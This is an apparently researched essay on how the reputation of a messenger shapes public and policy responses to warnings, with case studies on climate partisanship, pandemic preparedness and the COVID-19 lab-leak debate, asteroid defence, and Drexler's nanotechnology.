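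Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, compares climate change with evolution, another subject on which scientists agree. Conservatives who followed the news more were more sceptical about climate change, but following the news had no influence on their views of evolution. Conservatives therefore seem to have picked up much of their doubt about warming from political argument. Tesler's result doesn't show whether they were reacting against Democrats or agreeing with Republicans. Magnus, an econometrician, finds that social pressure shapes American opinion on climate change much more than the media do. If so, messages from either party may influence people largely through friends and neighbours.

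### Heninger's account

Jeffrey Heninger wrote a longer history of the division for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of artificial intelligence. *Environmentalism's Partisanship*, a summary of his report, argues that environmentalism became popular before it became partisan, and that a series of choices by particular people made it partisan. Climate scientists and environmentalists allied with Democrats in the 1980s and early 1990s and neglected Republicans who were still receptive. Fossil fuel companies then had an opportunity to ally with the Republicans.

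Gore is the central figure on the Democratic side. He had taken a class with Revelle, and in the early 1980s he led House hearings against Reagan's cuts to climate research. When Clinton chose him as his running mate in 1992, the Sierra Club and other environmental organisations that had mostly stayed out of party politics endorsed the ticket.

In 1993 the new administration proposed a tax on energy, measured in British thermal units. The tax was a clumsy way to limit warming because it covered nuclear and hydroelectric power, which emit almost no carbon dioxide. Industries demanded exemptions, and Congress eventually passed a much weaker tax on petrol instead. Republicans used the proposal against Democrats in the 1994 elections, when they won the House.

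The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 was a second defeat. That summer the Senate had voted unanimously against any treaty that limited emissions in rich countries but not in developing ones. The Clinton administration negotiated and signed such a treaty anyway, but never asked the Senate to approve it. Surveys taken before and after the public debate that autumn found little change in overall opinion, but strong Democrats had moved towards the administration's position and strong Republicans away from it.

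Heninger argues that the division did not help environmentalism. Public support stayed flat or fell. Congress passed far fewer major environmental laws after 1990 than in the previous three decades, and the Senate, which had approved four environmental treaties unanimously in the 1970s and 1980s, refused to approve four that the United States signed between 1989 and 2001. Presidents acted alone instead, and their successors reversed what they had done. Obama negotiated the Paris climate agreement, Trump left it, Biden rejoined and Trump left again.

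The evidence on laws is weaker than it looks. Congress had already regulated air, water and toxic waste by 1990, so fewer problems remained, and those were more expensive to solve. In *US Partisan Polarization on Climate Change*, Egan and Mullin (2023) also point to a large exception, the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which Democrats passed without a single Republican vote. It was the most consequential federal climate law up to then. They think growing agreement among Democrats made it possible. An earlier bill had failed in 2010, after more than one in six House Democrats voted against it. But a law that one party passes alone is easier to undo, and in 2025 Republicans cut back many of the act's tax credits.

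The claim about public support also depends on which survey question is used. According to Gallup, the share of Americans who blamed human activity for warming barely changed, from 61% in 2001 to 64% in 2026. But the share who expected warming to threaten their own way of life rose from 25% in 1997 to 45% in 2026. Partisanship did not obviously prevent that increase, though concern might have grown faster without it.

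### Advice for other movements

AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* applies this history to other causes, particularly AI safety. Heninger mainly recommends forming alliances with people and institutions in both parties, including congressional staff and analysts at conservative and liberal think tanks. He also thinks activists should keep trying after one party begins to turn against them. He notes that in 1995 only one conservative think tank regularly promoted climate scepticism, so environmentalists still had a chance to win over the others.

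He warns against proposing badly designed laws, because a defeat gives opponents something to campaign against. He also advises movements to avoid taking positions on unrelated subjects, since fewer people will agree with a movement on the environment, abortion and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict than on the environment alone. Local issues can help because they produce unusual partnerships across party lines. He recommends stating uncertainty openly in public messages and keeping factual claims separate from policy demands, because people who dislike the policy may otherwise reject the facts.

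Heninger compares AI safety to environmentalism in the 1960s or climate change in the 1980s because the movement is young and most people have not made up their minds about it. He wants it to seek support from people culturally very different from those now working on it. He admits that learning too much from one case is risky.

Merkley and Stecula's results give a reason to want prominent supporters in both parties. The warning about unrelated causes has weaker support, because Heninger concedes that it is unclear how closely environmental groups were tied to other causes when the division began.

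### Activists or industry?

A critic who reviewed Heninger's report as if for an academic conference would have rejected it. The critic was somewhat convinced that Clinton and Gore were partly to blame, but saw little evidence about environmentalists' own choices. Heninger rules out several other explanations and accepts the one that remains, which is risky when a historical change may have many causes. The critic also wanted to know exactly what activists should have done, and doubted that they could have produced a Republican counterpart to Gore.

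At least some Republicans were interested in climate change. Senator John Chafee, a Rhode Island Republican, held hearings on the greenhouse effect in 1986, at which Hansen testified. This supports Heninger's claim that Republicans were receptive, but it also suggests that climate advocates were not dealing only with Democrats. Chafee could do little to stop his party from changing after 1994.

The critic argues instead that a clash was inevitable. Fossil fuel companies and environmentalists each had enough power to win over a major party, and they came into conflict in the 1990s because that was when governments first proposed policies that would seriously reduce the companies' profits. On this view, a better-designed tax would have met just as much resistance, or perhaps more because it would have been more effective.

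Many scholars of climate politics hold industry and conservative organisations mostly responsible. *Climate Change Denial Skepticism*, a review of the literature, traces organised denial to both. In 1989 fossil fuel and manufacturing companies founded the Global Climate Coalition, which spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising and political contributions before closing in 2001. Dunlap and colleagues describe a "denial countermovement" of companies, think tanks, conservative media and a few dissenting scientists. In their account, Obama's election energised this network, and groups such as Americans for Prosperity directed the anger of the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, against climate legislation.

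Merkley and Stecula doubt that such campaigns reached many voters. They wrote in a magazine essay that there is relatively little evidence of a direct influence on the public, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate*. They also found that deniers appeared in no more than a quarter of news articles about climate change between 1984 and 2014. George Marshall, who founded the campaign group Climate Outreach, replied in the Breakthrough Institute's *Learning to Speak Across the Climate Divide* that a quarter is a lot. He argued that a confident performer with a good story will persuade more people than a nervous scientist who keeps adding caveats. He conceded that environmentalists had made little effort to understand people unlike themselves. One professional denier told him that while activists were writing reports nobody would read, his side was on conservative talk radio "day and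 night".

Voters could also have absorbed industry's arguments without hearing from industry directly. If a think tank persuades a Republican senator and the senator persuades voters, a count of deniers in news articles will miss much of the think tank's influence.

Conservative think tanks published only a handful of sceptical documents a year until about 1996. The parties had begun to divide over environmental spending some time before that, so these publications are a poor explanation for the start of that gap. The gap on global warming opened after 1997, when think tanks were publishing much more and Clinton and Gore were promoting Kyoto, so the dates do not settle what caused it.

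Egan and Mullin suggest two reasons why both sides' messages found a ready audience. Republican voters are more likely to work in carbon-intensive industries or live in places that depend on them. The usual remedies are also taxes and regulation, which Americans have long disagreed about. Global warming therefore became a positional issue once politicians proposed remedies.

Part of the dispute is about responsibility rather than causes. Heninger calls the choices of fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks more blameworthy than those of environmentalists. He focuses on environmentalists because other activists can control only their own behaviour. His advice could still be good even if industry did most of the damage.

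### Other countries

Heninger's best evidence that the division was avoidable is that the left and right differ less on climate in other countries. In 2021 the Pew Research Center asked people in 17 advanced economies whether they would change how they lived and worked to reduce the effects of climate change. In seven of them, including Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, the left and right showed no statistically significant difference. The American gap was almost twice as large as any other. Heninger also found no link between how much conflict people saw between their country's parties and how divided they were on climate. South Koreans reported intense party conflict, but their left and right hardly differed on this question.

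However, most of the undivided countries import nearly all their oil and gas, so they have no large fossil fuel industry for a party to defend. In Australia and Canada, which are big exporters, parties have fought bitterly over carbon taxes. This pattern fits the industry explanation at least as well as Heninger's. But Norway, a major oil exporter, has taxed carbon dioxide since 1991 without a comparable division, so a large industry alone does not seem to be enough to divide the parties.

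Agreement can also break down later. Margaret Thatcher called for international action on climate change at the United Nations in 1989, and British MPs passed the Climate Change Act almost unanimously in 2008. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal it.

### The American gap in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, 91% of Democrats said the country was doing too little to protect the environment, according to Yi and Brenan's *Poll: More Americans Think U.S. Doing Too Little on Environment*. That was the highest figure Gallup had recorded, and the party gap was also the largest on record. By March 2026, 44% of all Americans worried "a great deal" about climate change, close to the highest level since 1989, but only 6% of Republicans did, a new low.

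Kennedy and Pula (2026), in *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change*, found that 75% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans thought human activity was the main cause of warming. This 54-point gap is smaller than the 62 points Gallup found, partly because the Pew Research Center's question let people say they were not sure. The Republican figure was 20% in 2016, so it barely changed over a decade of fires, floods and political argument.

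Republicans still worry about some environmental problems. UPI (2026) reports that 38% of them worried a great deal about polluted drinking water, over six times as many as worried about climate change. Partisanship may not explain the whole difference, because polluted water is a local problem that people can often see or taste.

Some Republicans also support action without sharing the concern. Kennedy and Pula found that 54% of Republicans wanted the United States to take part in international efforts on climate change. They also found that 48% of Republicans under 30 thought the federal government was doing too little, compared with 21% of Republicans aged 50 and over. But even young Republicans were much less likely than Democrats of any age to say that human activity was the main cause of climate change.

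## Pandemic warnings before and during COVID-19

Early warnings about pandemics came from even more respectable people than early warnings about climate change did, and almost nobody opposed preparing for a pandemic. The history of pandemic warnings before 2020 is therefore a fairly good test of whether respectable messengers are enough.

### Prominent champions and irregular money

Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist, advised nine American administrations. He argued in *Pandemic as a Natural Evolutionary Phenomenon* that medical progress had hidden how vulnerable people still were to large-scale infection, and that they remained "dangerously ignorant about how to cope with viruses". The virologist Stephen Morse recalls in *Viral Traffic on the Move*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, helping to organise a government conference on emerging viruses in 1989. Lederberg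 then co-chaired an expert committee on the subject that reported in 1992.

Health officials readily accepted the warning but had little money to act on it. In a March 1991 letter, staff at the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, applauded Lederberg's leadership and called the subject "in need of some attention". But Satcher (1995), then the CDC's director, noted in *Emerging Infections* that three expert reports since 1987 had found the country's public health system eroding.

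More money came when people started dying of a new bird flu, H5N1. In November 2005 President George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for a flu pandemic, including $5 billion for vaccines and drugs (CIDRAP News, *Bush asks $7.1 billion to prepare for flu pandemic*, 2005). Both parties were interested. The Senate had voted a week earlier to add $8 billion, and Senator Tom Harkin, a Democrat, complained that Bush was asking for something senators had already done (Connecticut Public, 2005).

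Congress eventually provided $6.1 billion, or 86% of the request. The Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic Influenza* (2007) reports that pandemic flu money for the health department rose from $182 million in fiscal year 2005 to $5.7 billion in 2006, then fell to $100 million in 2007. Part of the drop was a matter of timing, because $2.3 billion of the 2006 money was what Bush had wanted for 2007. By November 2007, Congress had still not provided the $1.2 billion he wanted for 2008. The administration had opposed $625 million in extra emergency funds, saying its regular budget request was adequate.

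Later outbreaks produced similar bursts of emergency money:

| Outbreak | When Congress acted | Emergency funding |
|---|---|---|
| H5N1 bird flu | 2005–06 | $6.1 billion |
| H1N1 swine flu | 2009 | about $7.7 billion |
| Ebola | 2014 | $5.4 billion |
| Zika | 2016 | $1.1 billion |
| COVID-19 (first bill only) | March 2020 | $8.3 billion |

Routine federal grants to help states and cities prepare for health emergencies fell from about $940 million in 2002 to $675 million in 2020, before adjusting for inflation, according to the advocacy group Trust for America's Health. The government gave out about 85 million protective masks from its stockpile during the 2009 pandemic and replaced few.

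Famous people and official exercises didn't change this. Bill Gates said in a 2015 TED talk that a virus was more likely than a war to kill over ten million people in the next few decades. In 2019 the US Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise that simulated a flu pandemic that started in China and killed 586,000 Americans. The draft report on the exercise, which The New York Times published in March 2020, described a lack of funding and confusion over which agency was in charge.

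Voters may be part of the reason. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that Americans rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness, although a dollar of preparedness saved about $15 in later damage. Even a respected scientist who can get a meeting with a minister cannot easily change that incentive.

### The swine flu campaign of 1976

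Respectable people can also get a government to act quickly on a danger that never arrives. In February 1976, army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, caught a flu virus similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and tests suggested it had spread to more than 200 of them. The government's vaccine advisers recommended offering a vaccine to the whole population, though one adviser wanted to stockpile it instead.

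*Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) describes what followed. A memo to the health secretary argued that the administration "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". Another official's memo to the White House emphasised the 1918 pandemic, which the CDC had deliberately played down. Such a vivid example can start an availability cascade. President Gerald Ford then announced the programme alongside Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, who had developed the two main polio vaccines. All four congressional committees that considered the programme approved it.

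The programme vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks, but the pandemic never came. Officials stopped vaccinating in December after an apparent excess of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among people who had received the vaccine. The new health secretary dismissed Sencer, the CDC's director. Sencer had an obvious reason to defend the programme, and he and Millar maintain that it is better to overreact when lives are at stake. They concede that the decision to start vaccinating based on one outbreak is open to serious question. They also think Ford should not have been so visible, because his involvement made a medical decision look political.

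An amateur with the same evidence could hardly have started a national vaccination programme within weeks. The advisers' standing sped up the response but did not make the forecast more accurate. Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* describes an "enduring public backlash against flu vaccination". The false alarm may also have weakened belief in the threat of pandemics, but Congress still funded most of Bush's plan 30 years later.

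### Alarm and reassurance in early 2020

Chinese officials reported a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. Over the next ten weeks, some of the most insistent American warnings came from people with no standing on disease, while many officials and journalists were reassuring. There were plenty of exceptions on both sides:

| Date in 2020 | Who | What they said or did |
|---|---|---|
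| 21 January | Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious disease scientist | Said the virus was "not a major threat" to Americans |
| 25 January | Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, who later also warned about AI | Launched a broadcast called *War Room: Pandemic* |
| 28 January | Scott Gottlieb and Luciana Borio, former federal health officials | Called in The Wall Street Journal for action to prevent an American epidemic |
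| 30 January | Balaji Srinivasan, a technology investor | Asked on Twitter whether this was the pandemic that experts had long predicted |
| 31 January | Vox, a news site | Said on Twitter that it would not be a deadly pandemic |
| 1 February | The Washington Post | Called flu a much bigger threat "for now" |
| 24 February | Rush Limbaugh, a conservative radio host | Compared the virus to the common cold |
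| 25 February | Nancy Messonnier, a senior CDC official | Said the virus would spread in the United States and might severely disrupt daily life |
| 2 March | Bill de Blasio, mayor of New York | Encouraged people to go out on the town |
| 9 March | Tucker Carlson, a Fox News host | Told viewers that people they trusted had spent weeks minimising the problem |
| 16 March | The Trump administration | Asked Americans to avoid groups of more than ten |

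Some early alarms met with ridicule. When the news site Recode reported on 13 February that a venture capital firm was asking visitors not to shake hands, many readers thought the request was a typical Silicon Valley overreaction. Survivalists and members of internet forums were stocking up on masks by late January. On 29 February the surgeon general told the public to stop buying them, but five weeks later the CDC recommended face coverings.

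People had some reason to discount these warnings, because survivalists resembled the habitual alarmist in the Bayesian example. Survivalists had also prepared for an American Ebola epidemic in 2014, when only two people caught the disease in the United States.

Fear of embarrassment may have mattered too. In late February the blogger Jacob Falkovich published *Seeing the Smoke*, named after an experiment in which people in a room filling with smoke often did nothing if the others stayed calm. He told readers they could prepare for the virus without waiting for others' approval. His account of people waiting for others resembles Granovetter's threshold model, but he was describing his own acquaintances and had no data on officials.

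The mainstream position then changed within days, about seven weeks after Bannon's first broadcast about the virus. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic on 11 March, Trump declared a national emergency on 13 March, and California ordered its residents to stay at home on 19 March. The share of Americans naming the virus as the country's most important problem rose from 13% in Gallup's March poll to 45% in April.

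The unusual messengers probably didn't cause much of this delay. Gottlieb and Borio had excellent credentials and got no faster response. When Messonnier gave her warning from inside the government, Trump was reportedly furious about its effect on the stock market. France and Britain also waited until the second half of March to order people to stay at home, though few of their officials were probably reacting against Bannon or Srinivasan. Faulty CDC tests better explain American complacency, because they hid how far the virus had already spread.

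A trusted messenger did seem to affect some people's behaviour. The economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues compared the audiences of two Fox News hosts: Tucker Carlson, who took the virus seriously from early February, and Sean Hannity, who at first played it down. Carlson was not an expert, but he was not a fringe figure to his own viewers. They reported changing their behaviour earlier than Hannity's viewers did, and areas where Hannity was relatively more popular had more cases and deaths in the first weeks.

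Researchers at Columbia University estimated in May 2020 that if Americans had begun distancing one week earlier, about 36,000 fewer people would have died by 3 May. If an association with fringe messengers held officials back for even a few days, it could therefore have done serious harm, and this history doesn't rule out a delay that short.

### The laboratory hypothesis and Tom Cotton

The question of where the virus came from took much longer to receive serious attention. People soon mixed together the claims that China had built a weapon, that scientists had altered a virus in a laboratory, and that a natural virus had escaped by accident from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied bat coronaviruses.

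The weapon story appeared in late January 2020. *Misinformation in the United States Research Note* (2020) traces it to an article speculating about a link to a covert Chinese weapons programme, and describes Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, as spreading further unfounded speculation. Others think Cotton was more careful. Tablet recounts that on 30 January he cited a paper in the medical journal The Lancet, which found that 13 of the first 41 patients had no link to the Wuhan market where many people thought the outbreak began. In February he called a natural origin the most likely explanation and deliberate release "very unlikely", but said the possibility of an accident needed investigating.

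Journalists mostly treated these claims as the same. The New York Times called Cotton's claim a "fringe theory" and The Washington Post wrote that experts had "repeatedly debunked" it, according to *With Trump Out of White House, Media Suddenly Finds “Lab Leak Theory” Plausible*, a Heritage Foundation advocacy article. Political scientist Ian Bremmer argues in GZERO Media's *Lessons from the COVID lab leak fiasco* that commentators grouped Cotton with cranks because they were used to misinformation from the American right.

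On 19 February, 27 scientists published a statement in The Lancet condemning "conspiracy theories" that the virus did not have a natural origin. *Rational Discourse on Virology and Pandemics* points out that the statement's organiser funded and worked closely with the Wuhan institute. In March, five scientists wrote in Nature Medicine that they did not believe "any type of laboratory-based scenario is plausible", although some of them had privately suspected a few weeks earlier that the virus was engineered.

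Bannon made the association worse. In September 2020 two organisations linked to him released a paper in which Li-Meng Yan, a virologist from Hong Kong, argued that the virus was man-made. Other scientists found serious errors in it. From February to May 2021 Facebook removed posts claiming that the virus was man-made, though in principle this rule did not ban discussion of a laboratory accident.

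The lab-leak hypothesis became respectable in May 2021, when 18 scientists wrote in the journal Science that both a lab accident and a natural spillover from animals "remain viable". One was Ralph Baric, who had collaborated with the Wuhan institute and so had more to lose than most from an investigation. Because he was speaking against his own interest, his willingness to take the hypothesis seriously should have counted for more than Cotton's. President Joe Biden ordered an intelligence review later that month, and Facebook dropped its rule.

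### How much did the association matter?

A scientist and a journalist have both said that people's reactions to the lab-leak theory depended on who was promoting it. Alina Chan, a molecular biologist who signed the letter in Science, told NBC News that earlier "it was scarier to be associated with Trump", so people did not want to call publicly for an investigation. The journalist David Leonhardt said that many people had dismissed the theory "because of where it was coming from", according to The Washington Times (2021). This is the reputational mechanism that Kuran and Sunstein described, and it appears to have affected experts, who knew enough to see that the question was open.

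The left-leaning magazine Salon disputed this account. Its article *The media is being duped by Republicans on the lab leak theory* (2021) said that scientists had never fully discounted an accident and had only thought it less likely. A later Salon article (2021) argued that little had changed that spring except the amount of discussion. That claim has some support, since the letter in Science contained no decisive new evidence. But if the evidence had barely changed, the hypothesis's shift from disreputable in 2020 to acceptable in 2021 is harder to explain without considering who had been promoting it.

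The public was much less affected. Pew Research Center's *Nearly three-in-ten Americans believe COVID-19 was made in a lab* reported that 29% held that belief in March 2020. YouGov asked more broadly whether the virus had originated in a Chinese laboratory, and repeated the question in 2023. Mahoning Matters reported a later poll with the same answer options.

| Date | All adults who said it was definitely or probably true | Democrats | Republicans |
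|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | 49% | 33% | not given |
| June 2021 | 58% | 43% | 77% |
| March 2023 | 66% | 53% | 85% |
| May 2025 | 57% | 40% | 81% |

About half of Americans, including a third of Democrats, already believed the virus came from a laboratory when most newspapers were dismissing the idea. *Outsciencing the scientists*, a survey of seven European countries, found that at least a third of people in each country thought the virus had been released, either accidentally or deliberately. Presumably few of them knew who Cotton was.

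The size of the party gap depends on the question asked. In a July 2021 Politico-Harvard poll, 59% of Republicans and 52% of Democrats chose a laboratory over an infected animal as the source of the virus. The pollster called the gap unique because it was so small. Democrats' belief in a lab leak also seemed to respond to official sources. Morning Consult's *Record-High Share of Americans Believe the Coronavirus Leaked From Chinese Lab* (2023) found that the share of Democrats who held this belief rose ten points to 42% between late February and early March 2023, around the time news broke of an Energy Department assessment favouring a laboratory. But YouGov found similar levels of belief before and after that news.

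No experiment seems to have tested Cotton's effect by showing people the same claim attributed to him, to a virologist or to no one. *Framing the Origins of COVID-19*, an experiment with 1,071 Americans in spring 2020, varied the account of the virus's origin in a news story, so it cannot separate the speaker's effect from the message's.

A fair hearing in February 2020 might not have settled the question of COVID-19's origin. According to *The Case Against Fauci Was Never About the Origins of COVID-19* (Anderson, 2026), China had ordered laboratories on 3 January to hand over or destroy early samples, and workers had removed the market's animals without testing them. The 15-month delay in taking the question seriously may have reduced diplomatic pressure on China, but much of the evidence was probably out of reach before Cotton spoke.

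People took seven weeks to accept that the virus was dangerous, and full hospitals convinced them regardless of who had first raised the warning. No such event could show where the virus came from, so people had to rely for much longer on their opinion of those making the claim.

### The evidence on the virus's origin

The lab-leak hypothesis deserved consideration whether or not it was true, and most virologists think it is probably false. Michael Worobey, an evolutionary biologist, signed the letter in *Science* and then led research showing that the earliest known cases clustered around the Wuhan market. He put the chance that this was a coincidence at 1 in 10,000, according to NPR's *Animal spillover?* (2026). In June 2025, a WHO panel of 27 experts concluded that the weight of the available evidence suggested a spillover from animals, but that the origin would remain unsettled without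 more data.

Nobody has found the infected animal that passed the virus to people. Supporters of a laboratory origin also point out that the virus has a feature that helps it enter human cells, and that no other known closely related coronavirus has this feature. In 2018 the Wuhan institute and American partners proposed inserting such a feature into similar viruses, but the Pentagon's research agency refused to fund the project. The FBI favours a research-related origin with moderate confidence, and the CIA has also favoured one since January 2025, with low confidence.

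In 2025 the Trump administration replaced government pages of COVID-19 health information with The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025), which presents a laboratory leak as the true origin of the virus. The share of Democrats who believed in a laboratory origin was 13 points lower in May 2025 than in 2023. This drop is consistent with a negative source cue, in which people reject a claim because they distrust whoever is making it, but two polls cannot show what caused it.

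In July 2026 Fauci declined more than a hundred times to answer questions at a Senate hearing, on his lawyers' advice. The committee later voted along party lines to hold him in contempt (Associated Press, *Senate committee votes to hold Fauci in contempt for refusing to answer COVID questions*, 2026). NPR (2026) reported that the committee's chairman had released Fauci's diary as evidence of a cover-up, and that in one entry Fauci was "almost certain" of a natural origin but kept an open mind about a leak.

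Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), has since demanded an independent investigation of the 2020 paper in Nature Medicine. RealClearPolitics' *Plot To Discredit Covid Lab Leak Theory Must Be Probed* (2026) links to an article supporting the demand. Sanders (2026), in *The NIH’s bluff must be called over its ghostwriting probe demand*, argues that Bhattacharya has offered no evidence and that the journal should refuse.

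### Preparedness after the pandemic

The cycle of attention and neglect continued after COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans. The Biden administration proposed a $65 billion preparedness plan in 2021 and asked for $88 billion over five years in 2022, but Congress funded neither. Anderson notes that Trump's budget proposal for 2026 would have cut the NIH by $18 billion and the CDC by roughly half. Bush's experience showed that a president's proposal may not become law, but Bush had asked for more funding rather than less.

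By September 2021, at least 26 states had passed laws limiting public health officials' emergency powers, according to Kaiser Health News. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 87% in April 2020 to 73% in October 2023, and fell much more among Republicans. Felicia Goodrum, a virologist, told NPR in July 2026 that the country was less prepared for a pandemic than it had been in 2019, and blamed funding cuts and the fight over the virus's origin.

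The fight over origins is only one possible cause. Closed schools, mask rules and vaccine mandates burdened people who had never heard of the Wuhan institute. These measures turned a shared goal into a dispute about how to reach it, and most of the state laws concerned them. The early alarmists of January 2020 bear little of the blame, since several of them, including Bannon and Carlson, later became some of the loudest critics of the public health response.

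## Asteroid impacts and molecular nanotechnology

The nuclear freeze, the deficit, climate change and pandemics all became major public issues, so they can't show how often a fringe messenger's warning fails. Suppose that over several decades outsiders give 800 warnings about new dangers and respected figures give 200. Sixteen of the outsiders' warnings (2%) and 20 of the others (10%) eventually lead to a law. A historian who knows about the 36 successes but not the 964 failures will find that outsiders started 44% of the successes, and may conclude that a fringe start is hardly a handicap.

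Two less famous warnings make the sample a little more representative. People laughed at the dangers of asteroid impacts and self-replicating nanomachines. Governments now fund asteroid defense but have mostly lost interest in the nanomachines. Even these cases are not typical, since both became well known enough for scholars to write their histories.

### Asteroids and the giggle factor

The first people to warn about asteroids were well qualified. *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (Chapman, 1998), a participant's account, starts with Fletcher Watson, a Harvard astronomer who wrote about the danger in 1941. Harold Urey, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, later suggested that impacts might explain mass extinctions. Other scientists mostly ignored the idea. In the late 1960s an engineering class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) worked out how to stop an asteroid heading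 for Earth, but nothing came of that either.

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his geologist son Walter and two colleagues reported finding a large amount of iridium in a thin layer of rock at Gubbio, Italy. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust but more common in asteroids, and the layer dated from the time the dinosaurs died out. The team argued that an asteroid about six miles wide had caused the extinction. The next year NASA held a workshop on whether impacts still threatened civilisation. The participants drafted a 90-page report, but it never came out. Chapman interviewed those involved and concluded that the chairman, the geologist Eugene Shoemaker, had been too busy to finish it, though some people had suspected that NASA found it too controversial.

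Searching for dangerous asteroids did attract ridicule, though. Don Yeomans, who ran NASA's near-Earth object programme, recalled "the giggle factor" in an interview quoted in The Dish's *From Amnesia To Armageddon* (2013). People would laugh at the idea and ask when the last asteroid had hit. Columnists mocked Vice President Dan Quayle for raising the subject, although they had already been mocking him. Some scientists were wary too. The organisers of a 1988 conference on mass extinctions at first rejected a paper by Chapman and the astronomer David Morrison on the present danger, partly because they feared it would distort the discussion of the past.

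Congress was more receptive. In 1990, after lobbying by a society of aerospace engineers, a House committee told NASA to study how to find dangerous asteroids and how to deflect them. Morrison led the first study, the Spaceguard Survey, published in 1992. It proposed six telescopes that would cost $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run. Over 25 years, at a total cost of about $300 million, they would find 90% of the Earth-crossing asteroids more than a kilometre wide. Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro argued in 1994 that the hazard was well worth assessing because doing so was so cheap and a large enough collision would probably kill more than a billion people.

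### Weapons scientists

The study of deflection did the issue more harm than good. In January 1992 NASA sponsored a workshop at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory. Edward Teller, the physicist who had recommended missile defence to Reagan as a reply to the freeze campaign, was a prominent participant. His colleague Lowell Wood had argued that small, frequent asteroids were very dangerous, and as a result many participants arrived with plans to shoot them down using missile defence technology. According to Chapman, who was there, Wood's analysis was wrong because such small objects burn up harmlessly in the atmosphere. Teller also wanted to practise by deflecting a real asteroid with a bomb.

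Journalists grew more suspicious because the organisers kept them out. A Wall Street Journal headline read "Never mind the peace dividend, the killer asteroids are coming!"

Teller had better scientific credentials than almost anyone else in the debate. But he resembled the adviser in Letterie and Swank's model who would recommend a project whatever the facts. Sagan also objected that anyone able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could push one towards it. Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* has since argued that this fear deserves little weight.

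Distrust of the weapons scientists seems to have affected opinions about the remedy more than the danger. In an early 1993 poll, the psychologist Paul Slovic found that only 25% of Americans had heard of the impact hazard. Respondents were fairly willing to accept what scientists said about it but were cautious about plans to act, particularly military ones.

NASA still gave the issue little support. It printed few copies of the two reports, and a promised $1.5 million for detection had shrunk to under $500,000 by 1993. Chapman attributes this partly to the giggle factor and the controversy over Teller. However, the NASA official responsible also thought the hazard competed for money with the basic research he preferred, so he would have had a reason to resist even without the ridicule.

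### From Jupiter to DART

In July 1994, fragments of comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 struck Jupiter and left dark spots as large as the Earth, visible through small home telescopes. Before the last fragment hit, Congress had asked NASA for a plan to find the most dangerous asteroids. Shoemaker chaired the new committee but was again too busy, so its plan arrived nearly a year late. By then, what Kingdon calls the policy window had closed: the public had lost interest, a key congressional aide had left, and NASA advised against starting the survey because of its budget.

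A false alarm in March 1998 brought renewed attention to asteroid impacts. Astronomers announced that a mile-wide asteroid had a small chance of hitting the Earth in 2028, and withdrew the claim a day later. At a hearing in May, members of both parties criticised NASA for neglecting the subject, and two Hollywood films about impacts came out that summer. According to *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*, by Landis, Johnson and Fast, NASA was directed in 1998 to find 90% of the asteroids over a kilometre wide within ten years. In 2005 Congress extended the goal to objects over 140 metres wide, and NASA has still not finished that survey.

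The evidence was necessary but not enough to produce a programme. Chapman notes that estimates of the risk were robust by 1990 and not very different from those made decades earlier. But most scientists had since come to believe that an impact killed the dinosaurs, especially after geologists identified a huge crater in Mexico in 1991.

The low cost of telescopes also helped less than expected. The Space Review's *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research* (2022) reports that NASA was still spending under $4 million a year on the subject in 2009. The budget grew tenfold by 2014, mainly because NASA was planning to send astronauts to an asteroid. In 2013 a meteor exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, and injured more than a thousand people. NASA formally took on planetary defence in 2016, and on 26 September 2022 its DART spacecraft deliberately hit a small asteroid, Dimorphos, and shortened its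 orbit around a larger one by about half an hour.

A change of messengers explains very little of this progress, because Shoemaker, Morrison and Chapman were leading advocates before and after the comet. Even the military became useful once it offered telescopes instead of bombs. By mid-1998, an Air Force-supported programme was making more than half of the world's near-Earth object discoveries.

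People seem to have mostly stopped laughing at asteroid risk. Astronomers found asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024 and initially gave it a 1.3% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Later observations ruled out an impact that year. Kendal, Kujawa and Lubin (2026), in *Enabling planetary defense*, treat the episode as a reason to have international agreements ready before the next threat.

### Drexler's machines

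Eric Drexler was an engineer affiliated with MIT when he published *Engines of Creation* in 1986. He imagined "assemblers", machines the size of molecules that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves, by putting molecules together precisely. They might end pollution and greatly extend human life. But if the copying got out of control, the machines could consume everything on Earth and leave a mass of "grey goo". Drexler called this nanotechnology. He and Christine Peterson, then his wife, founded the Foresight Institute to prepare society for it.

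Granqvist and Laurila (2011), in *Rage against Self-replicating Machines*, used interviews, congressional hearings and 327 news items to trace how people received Drexler's ideas. Journalists and science fiction writers liked them. Politicians listened too, and in 1992 he testified at a hearing chaired by Al Gore, then a senator. Most scientists who had heard of him thought he was writing science fiction. He was therefore fringe mainly to specialists, unlike the asteroid researchers, who had specialists' respect but struggled to win anyone else's.

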